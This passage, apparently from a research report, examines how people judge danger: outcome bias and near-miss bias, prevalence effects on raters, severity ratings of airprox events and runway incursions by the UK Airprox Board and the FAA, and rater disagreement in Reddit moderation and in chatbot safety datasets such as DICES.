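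This result fits Dillon's distinction, since the blackened houses show what the disaster could have done. It also shows that repeated near misses don't always make people complacent. In the village with frequent disasters, a player's house would narrowly escape in about 9.1% of rounds and be hit in 0.9%, so near misses outnumbered hits by roughly ten to one. But the game differs from the hurricane scenarios in several ways at once. Players could see the damage and the odds, and many had already lost points to an earlier disaster.

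Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who faced two hurricane threats in 1996. Hurricane Bertha threatened the state but struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in residents' decisions about Fran. Forecasts, official orders and neighbours' advice can all outweigh a family's memory of one false alarm.

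People also differ in whether they tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two raters who differ in this tendency may give the same incident different danger labels even if they have the same facts and training.

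### Outcome bias

The ratings of the lucky manager are a case of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the outcome adds no relevant information. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the founding experiments, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one scenario, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Participants read either that the operation succeeded or that the man died, then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In other versions, the patient made the decision himself.

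Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this scenario with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance:

| Study | Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 692 online participants | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
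| Aiyer and colleagues, 692 online participants | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap is larger in the replication, probably because each participant saw only one ending. The students in 1988 rated both endings, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Incident reviewers are normally in the same position as the replication's participants, since a real event has only one ending.

The two studies differ on whether participants were breaking their own rules. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no, though their ratings showed the bias. Most of the replication's online participants thought it should count. The 44 who leaned the other way still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). So the large gap in the replication partly reflects a disagreement about what "evaluate the decision"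 means. A review form could reduce that part of the gap by defining the question. The bias among the 44 would remain, although its size is uncertain in so small a group.

Ratings also varied more after failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after success (0.81). Ratings of successful operations may have varied less because they were near the top of the scale, but if the pattern holds for incident reviews, reviewers will agree least about the decisions with the worst outcomes.

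Participants who read a medical story may suspect that the physician knew more than the story says. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles, and told 40 students that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. When a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, the students rated his choice 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on what would have happened if he had chosen differently. When he took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles, these missed outcomes affected ratings about half as much as actual outcomes did. This suggests that raters can take account of a harm that never occurred if someone explicitly describes it to them.

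In the last of the 1988 experiments, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose card decks on their behalf, with $20 for each red card. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, won, and switched to the known deck. Switching was a mistake, because a red card is evidence that the unknown deck contains more red than black. In another condition, the classmate drew a black card from the unknown deck and switched, which was correct, but lost again on the known deck. After seeing the winner, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After seeing the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

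### Hiding the outcome from raters

People who believe that the outcome should not count can still show outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey's students did. The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from them. The best direct evidence for this remedy comes from experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events and asked how likely various endings had been. According to Baron and Hershey's summary, people who knew the ending overestimated the probability that people who didn't know it would give it. The difference between the two groups measures the bias that hiding the outcome would prevent.

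The bypass scenario had no such group in either study, so its results cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. The card experiment partly answers this question, because its students stated how far they would trust the classmate before they saw any draws, and their trust later rose after wins and fell after losses. In the rover simulation, the participants who read nothing about near misses chose more cautiously. Hiding the history helped there because the history contained no useful information, but reviewers of a real incident cannot assume the same about its history.

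Hiding the outcome from reviewers can remove useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the decision maker knew things that the reviewer does not. If a reviewer has only a report with few details of a surgeon's decision, the patient's death makes it somewhat more likely that the surgeon overlooked something. How close the harm came is also part of the outcome, so a reviewer who cannot see the outcome can judge how risky the decision was but not whether a near miss occurred.

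A review board could avoid most of this conflict by asking reviewers for two ratings. They would first see the record up to the point where the outcome depended on luck, and rate the danger at that moment. They would then see the outcome and rate the event again. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the outcome changed each reviewer's judgment, but not how much of that change was justified.

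Milder remedies also have some support. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which participants showed less outcome bias when their attention was drawn to the decision maker's intentions before they gave a rating. In further experiments, MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after reading messages about accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk. Such messages might make people more critical of all events, including safe ones, so tests of them should also count false alarms.

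### When danger becomes rare

Raters may also change their standards as dangerous cases become rarer, and experiments have found shifts in both directions. In a study published in *Science* in 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The researchers called this widening of a category as clear examples become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change". It also occurred when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Neither warning participants about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

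If incident reviewers behave this way, their counts will understate progress. Suppose dangerous events fall from 100 to 20 in every 1,000, and another 300 events are doubtful. A reviewer who used to pass all the doubtful events now flags a tenth of them. Total flags fall from 100 to 50, so the count shows a 50% drop when dangerous events have fallen by 80%.

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people who searched cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers with this tendency would overstate progress as dangers became rarer, because they would overlook a growing share of those that remained.

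In signal detection terms, both effects are mainly shifts in the cut-off for saying "danger". The searchers' shift is easier to defend because a stricter cut-off produces fewer errors when targets are rare, though it is a poor policy at an airport, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Unlike people judging a single dot, searchers also have to decide when to stop looking, and those who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner.

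Feedback appears to be the most important difference between the tasks. In 2021 Wanyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues produced both effects with simple classification tasks. Participants became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and widened the category when they were not. Feedback shows people how rare the targets have become and keeps the category fixed. Without it, people seem to compare each case with recent ones, so a purplish dot looks bluer once the truly blue dots have gone. Levari argued in a 2022 paper that such comparisons can explain the widening.

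By this account, people who grade borderline incidents or rude messages without ever learning a correct answer risk widening their definition of danger, while people who search for something definite, such as a weapon or a tumour, risk missing it. The account is incomplete, though, because radiologists seldom get prompt feedback and still miss more cancers when cancers are rare. It probably also matters how definite the target is and whether people have to keep searching for it.

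Researchers have tested ways to reduce missed targets, with mixed results. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the extra misses of rare targets disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggested that many came from pressing a key too hastily. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe then used harder searches, and people continued to miss rare targets even when they could correct themselves. In other experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced the misses.

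### From scenarios to professionals

A short scenario can show that an event's ending affects a professional's judgment, but not how often or how strongly it does so at work. Professionals at work can ask for more data, argue with colleagues and revise an opinion, and they may have to defend it later. A scenario removes these safeguards, but it also removes some sources of bias, such as the wish to protect a friend or blame a department.

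Experience in the field gives limited protection against near-miss bias. The NASA staff and the hurricane experts showed the same bias as other participants. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liaw and colleagues that found weaker outcome bias in more senior doctors. Senior doctors may have learned to separate decisions from luck, or they may be more confident and generally less willing to change their minds.

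Experiments that use real cases come closer to ordinary work. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to do a familiar kind of review, judging the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

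In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect of rarity in a working clinic. They slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into the normal workload, where very few patients have cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

Professionals also react to narrow outcomes when their own results are at stake. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was too narrow to be informative. Airlines have a stronger incentive to learn from near misses, and they systematically collect reports of them. But Madsen, who studied how airlines learn from near misses, warned in a release on Newswise that near misses considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

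## Near-miss reports and severity ratings in aviation

A near miss between aircraft enters the records only if someone decides that it was one. The official term is "airprox", and its international definition specifies no distance. According to the UK Airprox Board's *Terms of Reference and Guidance for Members, Advisors and Observers* (2025), an airprox has occurred if a pilot or controller believes that the aircraft's spacing, positions and speed may have put safety at risk. The Board assesses every airprox reported in British airspace, so its work starts with pilots' and controllers' judgments of danger.

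Two pilots in the same encounter may disagree about whether it was dangerous. The UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) lists four possible findings for when one pilot saw the other aircraft and was not concerned, but the other pilot was worried. They range from a harmless sighting to a pilot who knowingly flew into conflict. If the worried pilot had not seen the other aircraft, there would probably have been no report.

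The duty to report also varies. Commercial crews and the military report through mandatory schemes, while private pilots choose whether to fill in a form on the Board's website or app. A rise in airprox among private aircraft may therefore reflect more danger or more reporting. Even a mandatory scheme covers only what people notice. If each of two pilots has a 60% chance of seeing the other, and the chances are independent, neither sees the other in 16% of encounters. In those encounters neither pilot can swerve, and nobody reports them unless a controller is watching.

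In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This encourages candour, but it gives people who think they broke a rule more reason to report than those who did nothing wrong. The number of ASRS reports is therefore a poor guide to how often a given type of event happens.

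The reports are more useful for finding out why a near miss happened. *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (2016), by Sybert Stroeve and colleagues at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the FAA, cites a study of 300 ASRS reports about runway incursions. A runway incursion is the presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway, or its protected area, where it should not be. The pilots described taking a wrong turn while taxiing, or accepting a clearance meant for another aircraft. A radar track would not show how the pilot experienced either mistake. The FAA has a similar voluntary programme for controllers, and one report to it revealed that staff in a tower could not see parts of the runway. The airport moved or removed the equipment that blocked the view, and did not need statistics to justify doing so.

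Changes in reporting can make a trend impossible to interpret. In 2012 the FAA moved the initial classification of runway events from local control towers to regional quality staff. Reported incursions rose by 30% between fiscal years 2011 and 2013, from 954 to 1,241. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting, but *Management Limitations May Hinder FAA's Ability to Fully Implement* (2014), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the data could not confirm this because the FAA had no baseline.

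People are likely to report a near collision under almost any rules, so changes in reporting rules should affect counts of the most severe events less than total counts. The Canadian Press' *Runway safety incidents on the rise in Canada* (2026) reports a record 639 incursions in 2024, but only about one high-risk event a year since 2018. However, counts of severe events are so small that a few rating decisions can change them substantially.

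### How the UK Airprox Board rates an event

The Board's staff assemble the facts of each airprox, including both sides' accounts and the findings of any outside investigation. They remove the names of people and companies, even from the version that Board members see. The members come from 17 disciplines, among them airline flying, gliding, drone operation and military air traffic control. They receive the files at least a week before each monthly meeting, where they assess 20 to 25 cases between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., or about 20 minutes per case.

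Staff propose a rating in advance for straightforward cases, and members can approve it with little discussion. An inspector introduces each of the other cases, and the members debate it. If they still disagree about the risk, the chair may call a vote. Each discipline has one vote, and the chair breaks a tie. The published report records the opposing views and the arguments for them. The pilots and controllers involved see a draft and can correct errors of fact, but the Board does not negotiate the rating with them.

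The Board considers discussion among so many experts one of its greatest strengths. A glider pilot may well notice something that an airline captain would miss. But because members discuss before rating, the final ratings don't show how closely they would have agreed on their own. The Board could easily find out by asking members to write down their letter ratings before the discussion starts.

The FAA also uses letters, for runway incursions, and the two systems look more alike than they are:

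| Letter | UK Airprox Board | FAA, runway incursions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision, with luck playing a major part | Collision narrowly avoided |
| B | Safety much reduced, or last-minute action averted a likely collision | Significant potential for collision |
| C | Safety degraded, but no risk of collision | Ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| D | Too little information, or conflicting information | No immediate safety consequences |
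| E | Normal safety standards applied | Not used |

In Britain, a D rating means that the risk could not be determined, while in the United States it is the mildest rating. ICAO's scheme for runway incursions uses E for events with too little information to rate, but the FAA does not use that category and rates every event. Some of its ratings must therefore rest on little evidence, and readers cannot tell which ones from the totals.

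The Board introduced the British E rating in 2011 to separate reports of harmless encounters from those in which safety was reduced but there was no risk of collision. Both would previously have been rated C, so the numbers of Cs before and after 2011 are not directly comparable.

Board members have to rate what happened, not what might have happened. They must also rate the risk that the aircraft would collide, not the harm a collision would have done, so two gliders and two airliners that pass in the same way should get the same letter. This second rule removes one source of disagreement among the three raters of the 50-foot pass described earlier, one of whom gave a lower score because few people were aboard.

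The ban on speculation is harder to obey. The guidance for category A refers to "providence", and a member who says that luck prevented a collision is claiming that the aircraft would have collided without it. The rule can sensibly exclude invented changes to the facts, such as asking what would have happened in cloud, but members cannot judge risk without considering what else could have happened.

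The rule also lets luck affect the rating. Suppose two pilots fail to see each other and pass 50 feet apart. The guidance points to an A. If they had made the same mistake but happened to pass well apart, it would point to a C, which expressly covers "fortuitous circumstances". The letters are therefore a more reliable measure of how close the aircraft came to colliding than of how dangerous the flying was.

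### The FAA's panel and the 2010 audit

A runway incursion in Allentown, Pennsylvania, on 19 September 2008 is an example of the FAA's category A. A small Cessna had landed and missed its exit when the controller cleared a regional jet to take off from the same runway. The jet's crew heard the Cessna pilot on the radio, abandoned the take-off and swerved, missing the Cessna by an estimated 10 feet.

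Rating the severity of a runway incursion usually takes judgment. The FAA's *Runway Incursions* lists five factors that affect severity: reaction time, evasive action, environmental conditions, speed and proximity. ICAO has a similar list of six. Neither list has a strict rule for weighing one factor against another, so a panel has to decide, for example, whether a hard swerve with 300 feet to spare is worse than a pass at 100 feet with no evasive action.

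According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Call to Action Plan for Runway Safety* (2010), the panel then had three members, one each from the FAA's airports, air traffic and aviation safety branches. If they did not all agree, the director of the Runway Safety Office decided, and the FAA kept no official record of the director's reasons. The FAA's own oversight office had warned in 2007 that phrases such as "narrowly avoided", "significant potential" and "ample time" did not distinguish the categories clearly enough.

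Severe incursions (categories A and B) fell from 24 in fiscal 2007 to 12 in fiscal 2009, and the FAA credited its safety plan. Traffic also fell by 14%, but as the FAA pointed out, this could not explain a drop of half. Even if near collisions depend on pairs of aircraft, and so fall with the square of traffic, 24 events would have become about 18. But the panel rated nearly 400 incursions as C in fiscal 2010. If it handled a similar number in 2009, rating six of them C instead of B would account for the remaining difference. The auditors did not show that this happened, but they complained that nobody could check.

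The panel rated two similar incursions differently. At Los Angeles in fiscal 2007, a Boeing 737 crossed the line where it should have waited while an Airbus was taking off, and the aircraft came within an estimated 50 feet of each other. The panel rated the event B. At Phoenix Deer Valley in fiscal 2009, the pilot of a small Piper took a clearance meant for another aircraft and crossed the line in front of a departing aircraft. The closest horizontal distance was again 50 feet, but the panel rated the event C.

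The FAA's reply weakens the example. At Los Angeles, both aircraft were still on the ground and, according to FAA records, 37 feet apart. At Phoenix, the departing aircraft was at least 150 feet up when it passed the intersection. The aircraft were also 50 feet apart horizontally, so the straight-line distance between them was at least 158 feet. The auditors had compared only the horizontal distances, and the different ratings are easy to defend once height is included.

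In its reply, the FAA also mentioned that the Los Angeles event involved two airliners, although its category definitions don't include the number of people aboard. If the panel gave weight to the fact that both aircraft were airliners, it was partly rating how bad a collision would have been, which the UK Airprox Board forbids. Otherwise, it is unclear why the FAA offered this fact as an explanation.

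A third event supports the auditors' case better. According to the database, a pilot had taken "evasive action" and missed a vehicle by 50 feet, yet the panel had rated the event C. The auditors thought it should have been an A or a B. Panel members explained that they had later obtained the pilot's statement, which nobody had added to the database. The pilot had seen the vehicle from a mile away, knew where it was and manoeuvred safely to land. The disagreement therefore came from a gap in the record rather than from inconsistent judgment.

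The FAA maintained that its panel was exceptionally consistent, but its reply gave no measure of agreement. Even a high percentage of agreement would have been weak evidence of consistency, because severe events are so rare that raters could agree on most incursions without agreeing on which were severe. NLR found that only about 1.2% of American incursions in fiscal years 2008 to 2013 were in category A or B.

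In response to the audit, the FAA agreed to keep the reasons for each rating, write a standard procedure for classification and have managers review the ratings every quarter. In October 2009 it had already moved the rating work to the Runway Safety Office, which oversees the programme for reducing incursions. This created a conflict of interest, because the FAA then had a target of no more than 0.45 severe incursions per million operations (take-offs and landings). Written reasons are a useful safeguard only if people outside the FAA read them.

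The basic method stayed the same through these changes. In 2014, the DOT Office of Inspector General described a committee from the same three areas of the FAA that rated reports after regional staff had checked them. The FAA's public definitions, last updated in 2022, still rely on the phrases "narrowly avoided", "significant potential" and "ample time".

### What a severity calculator can do

The FAA was also developing a computer model to rate incursions less subjectively. This kind of model applies fixed rules to facts such as the type of encounter, the closest distance and the visibility, and produces a letter rating. Two people who enter the same facts will always get the same rating, regardless of which cases they saw recently or any stake they have in the annual total.

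Contractors who tested the model for the FAA found that it could not cover every kind of incursion or every relevant factor in an incursion. In 2010, the DOT Office of Inspector General therefore did not consider it a full replacement for the panel. The events that do not fit the model's rules are likely to be unusual ones, and human raters may also find those hardest to agree on.

The calculator is also limited by the accuracy of its inputs. According to NLR, controllers, or sometimes pilots, estimated most of the closest distances in the FAA's reports by eye. Some reports give the distance between the aircraft while both were still on the ground, rather than when they were closest. For the Los Angeles event, the database listed 50 feet and the FAA's later account gave 37. If a calculator had a boundary at 40 feet, these two figures could lead to different letter ratings. Even a calculator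 that always gave the same rating for the same inputs would pass on any errors in the estimated distance.

The rules may also be wrong. If engineers design them to match the panel's past ratings, the rules will reproduce any bias the panel had, and high agreement with the panel will look like success.

### Rating the start of an incident instead of its end

Stroeve and colleagues think that both panels and calculators measure the wrong thing. They compared the FAA's letter ratings with the closest distances in its reports, and conclude that the ratings mainly reflect how close the aircraft came. In severe incursions, the aircraft usually came within 40 metres of each other horizontally. The distance was between 300 and 2,500 metres in most C events, and always more than 1,280 metres in D events that involved a conflict with another aircraft.

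Severity ratings for runway incursions depend on how close the aircraft came to colliding, partly by design, since proximity is the first factor on ICAO's list. Stroeve and colleagues object that proximity depends heavily on chance. A pilot who lines up on a runway without permission makes the same mistake whether another aircraft is about to land or is still miles away, but the incident may be rated A (most severe) in the first case and D (least severe) in the second. Safety managers then study the A-rated incident closely and learn little from the other. Experiments on outcome bias show that people make a similar mistake when they judge decisions by their results, but here the official scale requires raters to consider proximity.

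The researchers propose rating the danger at the moment the incursion began, using only what was true up to then. They sort each event into one of 169 main scenarios, with details such as aircraft size, visibility and position on the runway. A computer simulation then plays out the scenario many times. The simulated pilots and controllers vary in when they look, what they believe and how fast they react, and the share of runs that end in a collision is the risk. NLR gives these results for five real incursions, all of which involved an aircraft coming in to land:

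| What happened | FAA rating | Simulated chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft lined up near the runway's start without clearance; the other flew 50 feet above it | A | 1 in 33,000 |
| Turboprop entered the runway; a regional jet passed 200 feet above it | B | 1 in 170 |
| Light aircraft lined up near the runway's middle without clearance; the other broke off its landing a quarter of a mile out | C | 1 in 150,000 |
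| Light aircraft crossed the runway without clearance; the other broke off a quarter of a mile out | C | 1 in 280 |
| Lost pilot entered the runway; the other broke off a mile out | D | 1 in 420 |

The D event comes out 80 times as dangerous as the A event, mainly because of what the pilots believed. In the simulation, pilots who think they have permission to line up know that they are entering a runway and look for landing traffic, while pilots who think they are on an ordinary taxiway watch less carefully. When a large aircraft is landing in good visibility and a small one enters near the start of the runway, with the waiting line at a medium distance, the chance of collision is about 1 in 12,000 if the small aircraft's pilots mean to line up and 1 in 56 if they are lost.

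The proposal also uses far more data. Suppose pilots get lost and enter a runway 100 times a year, and another aircraft is close enough to make the event severe in 2% of cases. If better signs halve the number of lost pilots, the fall from 100 events to 50 would be obvious, but severe events would fall from an average of two a year to one, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

The proposal still relies on human judgment, because someone has to decide which scenario an event belongs to, and the most important fact is often missing. When the researchers sorted 232 incursions, 31% fitted more than one scenario, frequently because the report did not explain what a pilot or driver had been thinking. For the results above, they treated each possible scenario as equally likely. Suppose a report does not make clear whether the pilots in the example meant to line up or were lost. If both are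 equally likely, the chance of collision is about 1 in 110. If an analyst thinks there is only a 10% chance that they were lost, it is about 1 in 530. Two analysts' estimates for the same event could therefore differ nearly fivefold because they disagree about human causes, as trained coders often do.

The simulation is also difficult to check against accidents. The researchers counted eight accidents caused by runway incursions in the United States between 1998 and 2011. If the figure of 1 in 420 is right, it would take about 1,250 similar incursions for the chance of at least one collision to reach 95%, and about 100,000 for the first event in the table. An error in how carefully the simulated pilots look for traffic could therefore go undetected in accident counts for decades.

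One reason to keep recording outcomes is that they can be used to check simulations. *Re-Evaluating* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that the researchers consider information about how incursions develop and end valuable for validating their models. Near collisions are much more common than collisions, so they provide more data for this. If a simulation predicts that a certain kind of incursion will rarely bring aircraft within 50 feet of each other, and it happens several times in a year, the simulation is probably wrong. A cluster of close passes could also reveal a danger missing from the 169 scenarios.

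An event's outcome can also help an analyst infer missing facts about how it began. In the earlier example, an analyst might put the chance that the pilots were lost at 10% before learning how the event ended. The simulated collision risk is about 217 times as high for lost pilots. If the same ratio holds for very close passes, learning that the aircraft nearly collided should raise the analyst's estimate to about 96%.

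It therefore makes sense to rate the risk at the start of an encounter and the closest distance separately. The risk at the start is the better guide to which mistakes an airport should work to prevent. People can measure the closest distance, at least where radar or satellite positions replace estimates by eye, and use it to check the risk model. Combining the two into one letter rating causes problems. ICAO's factors already combine them, since visibility and the geometry of the encounter are known from the start, while the closest distance and any swerve come later.

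### A 44% rise from a base of nine

The FAA Safety Team's *New HNL Go-Around Procedures and RSAT Notes*, a notice to Honolulu pilots dated 7 August 2026, stated that severe runway incursions rose by 44% in 2025, while total incursions fell by about 1% to "over 1,600". It gave no count of severe incursions, but Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* noted that the FAA had reported nine in fiscal 2024, so the 2025 count should be 13.

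The arithmetic supports nine as the base, since it is the only number below 16 from which a whole-number increase rounds to 44%. It is less clear which 12 months the notice compares, as Ryan also noted. The calendar year fits "over 1,600" better than the fiscal year does. There were 1,758 incursions of all kinds in fiscal 2024, and 1% less is about 1,740. Megaproject's *U.S. Runway Safety Improved in 2024, FAA Data Shows*, a copy of an Aviation Week article, reports that the FAA had recorded 1,661 incursions for calendar 2024, and 1% less is about 1,644.

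But the same article gives only seven severe incursions for 2024, and no whole number is 44% above seven. The most likely explanation is that the FAA later raised its calendar-year count from seven to nine. The article warned that ratings could change as investigators finished their work, and FAA's *Runway Safety Statistics* gives a similar warning about all its incursion data. The notice may instead have combined a fiscal-year count of severe events with a calendar-year total.

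Ryan's article presents the rise alongside the Inspector General's criticism in "a March report". That report appears to date from March 2025, although a reader in August 2026 would take the phrase to mean March 2026. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) describes an audit of 12 March 2025 with the same central finding, that the FAA had no integrated way of analysing incursion data across the agency. The audit was published too early to assess the rise in 2025, but it is relevant to how well the FAA could explain a rise, because the FAA mostly analysed airports one at a time and its divisions did not fully share their data.

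Even if every rating is correct, the rise from nine severe incursions to 13 is too small to show that runways became more dangerous. If 22 incursions fell at random into two equally dangerous years, the split would be at least this uneven 52% of the time. The previous year's drop is harder to attribute to chance. Severe incursions fell from 22 in 2023 to seven in 2024 by the early count, and a random split would be at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. With the later count of nine, the figure is about 3%. Runways may have become safer in 2024, or the panel may have become more lenient.

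The ratings add uncertainty of their own. About 40% of incursions were in category C in fiscal 2008 to 2013, and if that share still holds, the panel now puts roughly 650 events a year there. Changing the ratings of two events in a year can transform the trend:

| Assumption | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine as the base, as Ryan inferred | 9 | 13 | +44% |
| Panel rates two of the 2025 events C instead of B | 9 | 11 | +22% |
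| Panel rates two more 2024 events B instead of C | 11 | 13 | +18% |
| Both changes | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Early count for 2024 | 7 | 13 | +86% |

Two events are about 0.3% of the category C events. A panel that mistakenly put 1% of its C events into category B would add six or seven to the severe count, an increase of about half over the 13 it reported. Such errors matter when the panel's membership, its guidance or the quality of the reports changes from one year to the next. If the error rate stayed the same, it would do little harm because it would raise both years' counts. The FAA could let readers judge this by publishing, beside each year's severe count, the number of events on which the panel was divided between B and C.

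## Disagreement over harmful content and unsafe AI replies

People who judge whether an online comment is hateful or a chatbot's reply is unsafe rarely have a measurement to rely on, like the distance between aircraft that a panel can use to rate a near collision. Platforms still remove comments based on their labels, and AI companies use the labels to train safety classifiers and test new models.

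### Moderators on Reddit

On the discussion site Reddit, volunteers moderate each community by approving or removing comments, often with help from bots that search for banned words. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected 4.3 million such decisions from 24 communities that publish their logs. They called a comment disputed if at least two moderators made conflicting decisions about it, and they report that one in seven cases were disputed.

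One in seven is the share of log entries, though, and each disputed comment has at least two entries. So at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or one in 13, were disputed. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". That kind of error comes from a bad filter, not a difference of opinion about harmful speech. Only 8% of the disputes, or at most 0.6% of all the comments, began and ended with a human decision.

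The true rate of disagreement between people is probably much higher. The log records a human dispute only if a second moderator looks at the comment and chooses to reverse the first moderator's decision, and most comments have a single entry. Airprox files have the same gap because they contain only encounters that somebody reported.

Disputes were more common where a moderator had to guess what the writer meant. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed comments with a usable reason in the log, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading (a coordinated invasion by users of another community) were also more common among disputed comments. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed comments and almost none of the undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disagreed over rules about format, such as a minimum length, which anyone can check.

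Bad word filters explain some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Alipour and colleagues trained a language model to predict the final decision from the comment's text. The model did worse on comments that people had disputed among themselves than on undisputed ones, and better on comments where a person had corrected a bot.

When one moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had on average 51 days' more experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, but it could also mean that senior moderators feel freer to overrule others. The study treats the last decision as correct, so it cannot show which moderator was right.

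### Many raters, the same posts and conversations

Researchers can measure disagreement more directly by giving many people the same items. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,554 social media posts that about 4,300 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every post from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 3 or higher as "offensive". Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.11 both among women and among men, so agreement was only slightly better than chance.

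Raters' region and age affected how much they agreed, but their gender made little difference. North Americans had an alpha of 0.143 with one another and 0.110 with everyone else, a statistically significant but small difference. Two North Americans disagreed 86% as often as chance would predict, while a North American and someone from another region disagreed 89% as often. So most of the disagreement would remain if a company hired all its raters from one region.

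The same team also analysed DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups, and had each of them judge the same 350 conversations. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation. Some were about whether it could directly help someone cause serious and immediate harm. Others covered hatred, demonstrably false claims, political controversy, and the promotion of brands or celebrities. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall judgment of the conversation was recorded as unsafe.

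Just over 60% of the overall labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Prabhakaran and colleagues found an alpha of about 0.17 between men and women, which means a randomly chosen man and woman would give the same label to about 57% of the conversations, compared with about 48% by chance. Kappa was low among the prison GPs partly because harm was rare, but here a third of the labels were "unsafe", so rarity does not explain the low alpha. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels, but a two-to-one imbalance has only a small effect on alpha.

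The scoring rule probably contributed. A rater who mistakenly ticks "yes" on 2% of questions, independently, will call about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, because each conversation has 16 questions and a single "yes" marks it unsafe. The rule can also hide disagreement. If one rater objects to a racist remark and another to the mention of a brand, both record "unsafe" and count as agreeing.

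In DICES, neither age nor gender alone predicted agreement, but combinations of ethnicity and gender did. Alpha was 0.24 among Latina women and 0.07 among Asian women. White men agreed with one another more than with other raters, and they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But these groups were small (nine White men and nine Asian women), and most of the differences were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of groups they tested.

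Google's own trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert gave each label, and a pool of five checked it. The crowd majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" on 30%, and only the crowd majority did on 4%.

The researchers aimed for a sample in which about half the conversations were unsafe. If the experts called half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority flagged 40% of those and 8% of the rest. Measured against the experts, the crowd would have a *c* of about 0.83, which indicates a clear reluctance to call a conversation unsafe. But the experts also write the guidelines that raters follow. The crowd may have overlooked dangers, or may have thought that praising a celebrity is not a safety problem. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless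 or confused answers.

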